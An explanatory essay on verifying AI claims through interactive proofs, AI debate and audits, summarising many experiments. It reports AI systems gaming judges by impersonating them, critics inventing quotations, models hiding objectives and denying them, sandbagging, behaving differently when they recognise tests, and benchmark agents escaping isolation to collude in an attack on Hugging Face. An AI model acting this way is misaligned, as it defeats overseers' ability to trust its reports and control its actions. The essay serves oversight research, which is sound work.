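The evidence $M$ starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. A person willing to run a risk $\delta$ of accepting a false claim accepts the claim when $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a 5% risk. If each check catches a false claim half the time and the person makes no mistakes, five passes are enough. If the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, $\bar q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the person needs six.

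### What the two theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem covers false claims. Whatever strategy the model uses,

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim false}) \le \delta.$$

When the claim is false, each check multiplies $M$ by $1/\bar q$ with a probability of at most $\bar q$, and otherwise sets it to 0 and ends the review, so $M$ does not grow on average. Since $M$ also starts at 1 and never falls below 0, the chance that it reaches 20 for a false claim is at most 1 in 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

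The completeness theorem covers true claims from an honest model. Let $a_m$ be the lowest chance that the model gives an adequate answer in round $m$, and $c_m$ the lowest chance that the person then checks it correctly. If $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and $K$ is no more than $T$, then

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim true}) \ge \prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m.$$

Even if a model answers adequately 99% of the time and a person checks correctly 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of completing 20 rounds without an error by either is only about 55%.

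The soundness theorem doesn't require the model to be honest, and neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent. The demanding assumption is $c$, which has to hold at every point in the review, even against a model that gives accurate answers but arranges them so that the person is likely to misread them. An average success rate among volunteers would not establish this, and Zhang and colleagues have not measured $c$ for anyone.

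### A schedule with 20 requirements

Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule as their running example, and a small version of it shows what the guarantees require. An AI system has drawn up a schedule that its operator claims has no conflicts. The claim is true if the schedule meets all 20 requirements on a list, for instance that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser writes the list before the review, so the model can't influence it. In each round she draws one of the 20 at random, with repeats possible, and compares the schedule with her own records. She always notices if the requirement she checks is violated, but she mistakenly fails a satisfied requirement 2% of the time.

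If the schedule violates one requirement, each check misses it with probability 0.95, so it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. But a correct schedule passes all 59 checks with a probability of only $0.98^{59}$, or about 30%. If the schedule violates five requirements, each check misses them all with probability 0.75, and 11 checks are enough.

| Review | Most often accepts a bad schedule | Accepts a correct schedule |
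|---|---|---|
| 59 random checks, one violation | 4.8% | 30% |
| 11 random checks, five violations | 4.2% | 80% |
| Each requirement once, any number of violations | 0% | 67% |

The figures for bad schedules are upper limits, because the organiser's misreadings would also lead her to reject some of them. If she knew that she misread exactly 2% of satisfied requirements, she could stop after 42 checks in the first case. The theorem does not rely on these misreadings, which seems sensible, since she might make fewer of them than expected.

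When there is only one violation, random checking is worse than going through all 20 checks on the list, which misses nothing and passes more than twice as many correct schedules. Drawing without repeats hardly helps, because she would need to make 19 of the 20 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the violation.

Sampling helps when a false claim would have to be wrong in many places. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser needs roughly 3 checks divided by the share of requirements that the schedule violates, however long the list is. If a quarter of the requirements fail, 11 checks are enough for a list of 20 or 20,000. If only one fails, she needs about three times as many checks as there are items on the list. Zhang and colleagues work out such a case with 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly. She needs 332 passes, or 1,663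 if only one question in five is random, but the budget they imagine is 20.

The organiser also doesn't know how many violations there are. If there is only one violation and she makes 11 checks, she may miss it up to 57% of the time. Passing 11 checks is therefore good evidence that the schedule violates fewer than five requirements, which is a weaker claim than the operator's. A speaker who knows that her two sessions overlap doesn't need to sample, because she can point to the two entries and settle the matter with one check.

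Misreadings do the most damage here because a single failure ends the review. The organiser could instead recheck any requirement that fails. If her second reading is independent of her first, she wrongly fails a satisfied requirement only 0.04% of the time, and a correct schedule passes 59 checks about 98% of the time. This departs from the protocol, but a reviewer hearing a real complaint should probably do it. She would need one extra look at each failure, and a real violation in this example would fail again.

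### One large check or many small ones

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that is hard to carry out without error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a claimed product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables again is an exact check, but a person gets it wrong about 6% of the time, so the risk of accepting a false product exceeds a 5% target. Freivalds' check instead multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. Five such checks reduce the risk to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time.

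They chose the error rates for this example themselves. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, the full multiplication meets both targets and the small checks lose their advantage. Splitting the work also leaves less of the person's time for each check, and each check adds another chance to reject a true claim, so a long review can be worse than a short one. If the organiser wants to accept at least 80% of correct schedules without second looks, she can use only 11 checks, so no number of random checks would let her meet that target and also guard against a single violation.

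Splitting a claim also works only if every false claim fails the check on at least one piece. This is true by definition for a list of scheduling requirements, but may not be for a long argument. In a 2020 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and others showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

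### When a language model does the checking

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second, usually smaller, model took the person's place. It could accept the first model's answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) and use two sets of hard exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives the share of initial answers that the second model accepted without revision.

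| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

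On GPQA, Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right, but on the harder exam it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. *Trust but Verify* attributes this failure to Haiku's lack of the knowledge needed to judge the subject. In two further tests on GPQA, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance.

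The runs don't show how reliable a human reviewer would be, because no person took part, and a model doesn't get tired and isn't held accountable for its verdict. The second model's error rates also aren't examples of the $\delta$ in the theorem, because it carried out no prescribed checks and applied no threshold. The theorem covers every strategy, so results from two deceptive ones are little evidence about it. The runs do show that a checker that doesn't understand the subject can carry out the steps of a cross-examination and learn nothing, and the same could happen to a lay tribunal.

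### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can also train a model to write answers that weaker readers can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers tried this with school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether each one was correct.

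The researchers then trained a large model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on human judgments.

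The same training taught the model to hide its errors better. People found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, though this comes from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed. The helpful model was also less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

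Kim and Lee largely avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator and 57.0% without it, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

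In theory, a translator is useful to someone contesting a decision. It should keep the system's answer even when that answer is wrong, and a good translation would make the error easy to find. It provides a justification that people can test, though this isn't meant to explain how the first model reached its answer. However, both training methods need problems with known answers, and most contested decisions don't have one.

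Without such training, models do not seem to become easier to check as they improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how much it helped the weaker models complete the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the best-performing models helped least.

### Which decisions allow such checks

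The guarantee requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks that have a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. Without these, an outsider has no guarantee, however long they question the system.

Mathematical proofs, computer programs and schedules often meet both conditions. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and Dafny does something similar for claims about software. An outsider who uses them doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But a model may fail to prove something true. Shu and colleagues gave ten language models 100 tasks that each required convincing a strict verifier of a true claim. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 62. On the tasks with several rounds of questions, 44% of its failures involved mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools.

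A proof covers only the claim as written. A program can provably meet a specification that leaves out what its users wanted, and a schedule can match records that are out of date.

Many decisions about people also contain claims that are either true or false. A reviewer can check whether a lender's file has the right income, whether the stated model gives the stated score, and whether that score is below the cut-off. An operator's secrecy matters most for these checks because someone has to run the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a type of interactive proof, reveal only that a claim is true, so they could in principle allow such a check without exposing a trade secret. Zhang and colleagues show only that stopping a review early preserves this property if the full review has it, and they don't construct such a proof for conversations with a language model.

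The forecast behind the score is harder to check, because no record shows on the day of the refusal whether the applicant would repay, and if she never gets the loan, nobody will find out. There is also no list of requirements that a false forecast must violate. Past applicants' repayment records can show whether the model's probabilities are right on average, but not whether it was wrong about her.

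Value judgments may have no agreed truth value. No check will disprove the view that the neighbours' quiet matters more than the musician's need for a flat. Chen and colleagues partly get around this problem by treating a human's answers as the standard of correctness. In their example, every passage of a long contract has to satisfy an expert. A single model has to show that the expert would approve the whole contract, and the verifier asks the expert about only a few passages.

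This works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the expert's answers changed. If the result can depend on any single answer, the verifier has to check them all, as the organiser did when one conflict could spoil the schedule. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. Even then, the proof shows only what the chosen people would say. In the musician's case, somebody would first have to decide whom to ask, and he and the neighbours would probably suggest different people.

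## Having a second AI argue the other side

If the musician questions the landlord's agent about his rejection, the agent will defend its decision, and he will have only its answers to judge by. Researchers call this a consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and a judge questions it before deciding. Crane was in a consultancy when he asked the agent why it had deleted his database. A tribunal that hears only from a lender's software is in one too. A good question may expose a contradiction, but the AI has no reason to raise an objection that the questioner missed.

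A second AI could argue against a contested decision in a debate, where two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. The two AIs take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A tribunal could hear a complaint in the same format, although most research on debate concerns training.

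### Why a lie might lose

Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the landlord's agent claims that a court once evicted the musician. An AI arguing for the musician can ask which court and when, and anyone can check the answer. If the claim is a lie, the agent has to keep every later statement consistent with it, and the opposing AI can expose the lie by finding one contradiction.

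Irving and colleagues also argued mathematically that debate between perfect players lets a judge who can do only a modest amount of work settle any question in the large class covered by Shamir's theorem. Without a debate, that judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check.

Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win from a certain position in a board game. To check this alone, a judge would have to consider every reply Black could make, every answer to each reply, and so on. In a debate, the first AI plays White, a second plays Black, and the judge only has to watch one game and see who wins. If the claim is true, White has a good answer to anything Black tries, and if it is false, Black has a defence and will play it.

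In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

The theorem assumes perfect players, but perfect play may take an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes debates in which the side with the right answer can expect the higher reward even when its computing power is limited.

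### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debate game, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

The judge can't read a long argument in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's reasoning, spelled out in steps a human could judge, might be too long for even the AI to write down. The debaters therefore split a claim into smaller claims and examine only a few of them.

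Suppose a lender's AI calls an applicant a bad risk based on 100 smaller estimates, and the applicant's AI argues the other side. One estimate is badly wrong, but neither AI can tell which. The applicant's AI may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but if it has to attack one estimate, it will pick a correct one 99 times out of 100. When the attack fails, the judge accepts the lender's argument. The judge would have seen the same failed attack if all 100 estimates had been correct.

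In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover has to dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that part.

In the lender's case, the estimator could give each of the 100 estimates a probability of 0.99. To show that one of these figures is wrong, the prover would have to know where the flaw is, and it doesn't. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 estimates are right is

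$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without naming a faulty estimate. This is a simplified version of the proof, which relies on the prover being unable to distinguish the flawed part from the sound ones with the computing power it has.

An estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps were correct, giving each a probability of 0.99 would make the conclusion look doubtful. The guarantee therefore requires the honest side to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. An argument with several independent reasons may be stable, but one that needs all 100 steps to hold is not. Some true claims may have no stable argument. The honest side also needs roughly as much computing power as its opponent, and the theorem doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play this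 well.

A reviewer can use the idea without the mathematics. If the applicant's AI can't find the error, it can still fairly object that a chain of 100 uncertain steps doesn't support a confident conclusion. The reviewer could then ask the lender for an argument that depends on fewer steps.

### How well people judge debates

Early experiments with language models gave different results depending on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates helped both people and weaker models answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on additional tasks such as maths and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judges, and found smaller and less consistent gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that when the text was hidden from judges,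 some of the benefit came from debaters passing on evidence rather than judges checking it better.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions where the debaters had no secret text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each participant first said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed, then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

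In the debate condition, they next read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for a different statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, and the table gives the main results.

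| Set-up | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After reading a debate, 19 of the 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement. But their final accuracy was 57.6%, which is poor when there are only two options. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this score is compatible with guessing.

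The size of the gain also depends on whom the researchers recruited. They balanced the sample so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among the other participants and from 20% to 44% among those with a false belief, who were still wrong more often than right after the debate. If nine in ten participants had started with the right general belief and each group had improved by the same amount, the average gain would have been about 10 points instead of 16.

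Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while 18 of the 80 participants switched to the wrong answer and 16 to the right one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, because the researchers sometimes made the consultant defend a wrong answer, whereas a lender's system defends the decision it reached, which may usually be right. But for an applicant who was wrongly refused, the relevant sessions are those in which the consultant defended a wrong answer.

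### Juries

Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Majority voting increases accuracy when each person is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less often than that. If three people judge independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but about 40% of the time when each has a 43% chance. This may be why the majorities improved by 19 points while their members improved by 13.

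Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy among people who had read the debate: 63% were right before talking it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, and 62% were right afterward. A three-member tribunal might therefore benefit from recording each member's view before they confer. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, people who rated their confidence after a debate at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

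### When the judge is another AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so an operator might prefer to use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debaters could give them less new information.

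Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. In their setup, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its answer. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model, which can see the whole problem, judges whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition is a form of consultancy with no critic, in which the first model still argues for an answer it chose itself, so it is never forced to defend a false one.

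The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A second advocate for the same answer, tested on the programming problems, did not help as much as the critic, so the critic's independence seems to matter more than the extra computation.

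In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also checked less. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a tribunal could make the same mistake if it treated an AI's objection as expert testimony instead of checking it.

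In the pairings where the critic helped, later rounds of debate rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for a routine complaint.

### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

For a model trained to win debates, misleading the judge may be easier than being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this with competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model to solve the problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, accepted its answer. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to see when the judge was wrong.

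When the model had no opponent, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

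However, this worked only because the critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long texts, and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

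Even with a limit, the critic still nitpicked. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for attacking them and learned to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic's arguments included invented quotations and false claims that the first side had misread the problem. Letting the first side reply restored some of the judge's reliability, so a right of reply may help more when the judge is weak or the critic has been trained to win.

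Another of their experiments bears on the assumption that truth has an advantage. They used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions when they trained it only for that. So an AI may be able to tell that a decision is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

### Persuasion without accuracy

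People can be persuaded by weak arguments too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, 56 elite competitive debaters tried to change people's views on British policy in a text chat. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. AI systems given the same task shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

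The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the speaker's claims were false.

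This is a serious problem for the idea that the better argument wins, though the experiment differs from a hearing in important ways. The participants were giving opinions on policy, had no file to check, and heard from one side only, so they were in something like a consultancy. The effect also fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up, typically ten months later. That drop would rarely help an applicant, because a reviewer will usually have ruled by then.

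Debate helps because a second AI can answer as fast as the first, and a word limit stops either side from overwhelming the judge with claims. When an untrained applicant argues against a lender's AI, the reviewer has no second AI to rely on, and there is a word limit only if somebody imposes one. But a 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error, and short claims can still be false. Limiting the number of claims and requiring each to cite an entry in the file might work better, though nobody tried this in these experiments.

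### Who would argue for the applicant

These experiments used facts, puzzles and policy opinions, and the researchers supplied the AI. In a real complaint, somebody has to choose and pay for the opposing AI. If the lender chooses, it has a reason to pick a weak one, and the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic no better than the judge adds nothing. The applicant would then get a hearing that only looks fair. If applicants bring their own, the wealthier ones will bring better models. A tribunal could give everyone the same model, but it would still depend on the model's developer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could influence disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

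Two copies of one model may also miss the same mistakes. Using the same model twice can still help, as judges often benefited in the 2026 debate experiments described above, where one model played both sides. A copy told to attack an answer may notice an error that the first copy missed, but it can't point out a mistake that neither copy can recognise. At PocketOS, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 might have questioned the deletion, or it might have made the same assumption about what the command would affect.

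Juries of identical models had a similar weakness. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had panels of three discuss a debate. Copies that held the right answer against the majority gave it up 26% of the time, while copies that held the wrong answer against the majority switched to the right one only 18% of the time. Panels of seven copies were not significantly more accurate. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, the pattern reversed, with figures of 11% and 28%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Still, it seems sensible to take the opposing AI from a different developer, and any AI judge from a third.

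The applicant's AI also needs the same evidence as the lender's. In the experiments where judges couldn't see the text, both debaters could, so each could catch the other misquoting it. If the lender's AI cites two missed payments from a file the applicant's AI doesn't have, the applicant's AI can only question them. If both had the decision record and the data behind it, the applicant's AI could check whether the payments belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant may also know things that aren't in any file, such as a bank's promise to correct the entry, and her AI can use them only if somebody asks her.

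## What auditors need to see and who can require it

An AI arguing for a rejected applicant can use only the evidence it is given, usually a single file. A musician rejected by a landlord's AI agent may suspect that it generally turns down applicants with foreign surnames, but nobody can show that from his application alone. An auditor could send the agent thousands of test applications, read its instructions or inspect the underlying model. How much the auditor can prove depends on which of these the landlord and the model's developer allow.

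### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests.

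A black-box auditor can refute a sweeping claim fairly easily. If the landlord says that surnames make no difference, the auditor can submit the same applications under different surnames, and a clear gap in rejection rates disproves the claim. Finding no gap proves much less, because the agent might react to a surname only when it is combined with something the auditor never tried, such as a certain occupation. With a fair sample of last year's applicants, the auditor can confirm a claim about averages, for instance that the agent rejected two groups of them at similar rates. But no finite number of queries can show that a failure never happens, unless the auditor assumes more about the system.

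With black-box access, auditors also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for an answer. If a filter blocks harmful text that the model still produces, the auditor sees only a refusal. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Further training can bring back abilities that the developer had suppressed, which refutes a claim that the model no longer has them. An auditor can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of pandering to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal,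 the model probably can't adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. The same test would work for surnames. The result isn't proof either way, because the classifier may be too weak to find a signal, and a signal that is present may not affect the decision. Researchers can't yet analyse a large model's workings thoroughly.

Documents and data help auditors check claims about what the developer did, such as that it ran a certain test or that nobody knew about a fault. Auditors of widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. If the people who rated a model's answers in training came mostly from one social group, the auditor knows which biases to test for. But documents and data can't establish how the finished model behaves, because clean data and careful procedures can still produce a faulty model.

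| Claim | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surnames never affect the result" | Can refute it, can't confirm it | Can refute it or strengthen the case for it | Can reveal an instruction or biased data that contradicts it |
| "The agent rejected both groups at similar rates last year" | Can estimate the rates from a fair sample | Adds little | Can confirm or refute it from the decision records |
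| "The model has lost a dangerous ability" | Can refute it if a prompt brings the ability out | Can refute it more reliably by further training | Can show how the developer tried to remove it |
| "We tested for this before release" | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Can confirm or refute it |

An audited company can make its explanations look acceptable, so an auditor should rely mainly on evidence the company did not prepare for the audit, such as old decision records, logs and the auditor's own tests.

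Developers object that wider access could expose their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box tests through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. The risk of leaks justifies precautions, but it is a poor reason to limit every audit to queries.

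### Hidden objectives as a test of auditors

An ordinary audit that finds nothing is hard to judge, because the system may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault. Researchers address this by planting a fault and asking auditors to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They gave it documents describing invented flaws in those programs, and it learned to exploit the flaws, including some it had not been trained to exploit. It also learned not to admit this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

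This fits the argument for wider access, but only four teams took part. The losing team lacked the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. Access to the data may have made the game easier than a real audit, since teams could search it and find documents about the flaws.

AI agents have done worse at the same game. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an auditing agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

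A later benchmark complicates the case for white-box access. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Their auditing agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but tools that worked well on their own often helped the agent little when it had to decide how to use them. An auditor with wider access can therefore find more, but also needs the skill to use that access.

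Auditing is harder when a model deliberately performs badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. The second team's black-box methods failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Further training worked better, and even one correct demonstration could restore a model's full performance. But such training can also improve a model that isn't hiding its abilities, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model was underperforming on purpose.

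These games show whether an auditor can find a fault that researchers planted and can already describe. A fault that arose on its own may be less clear-cut, and nobody can tell the auditor afterwards whether the answer was right.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, much as a restaurant can clean its kitchen for the day when it recognises the health inspector. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model may have been trained to respond more cautiously to certain kinds of question.

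In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

Suppose that an auditor sends the landlord's agent 300 test applications and finds no discrimination. If the agent treats tests like real applications, and if it discriminated in 1% of such cases, the chance of 300 clean results would be

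$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Now suppose that the agent recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 30 of the 300 applications are then informative. An agent that discriminates in 10% of real cases would do so in only 1% of the tests, so it would again have a 5% chance of a clean result. The same audit now rules out only rates above about 10%. If the agent recognises every test, the audit rules out nothing. The auditor usually doesn't know how many of the tests the agent recognises.

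More realistic tests would help solve this, as would records of real decisions the agent made without an auditor present. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't, because the agent may recognise all of them. Auditors could also use white-box access, which lets them study the model's internals. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it misbehaved more often in some tests. That suggests the original results were too favourable, though changing a model's internal activity can also affect its behaviour in other ways.

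### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After a serious incident, an auditor can study how a system behaved when nobody was testing its honesty. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

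Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they could establish about the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

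On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then added about 200 more and, late on the last day, the agents' full main message board. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

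OpenAI then supplied 1,196 more transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. All included the agents' original chains of thought. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and identified a likely author for 99. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That wording is somewhat stronger than the sample supports, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

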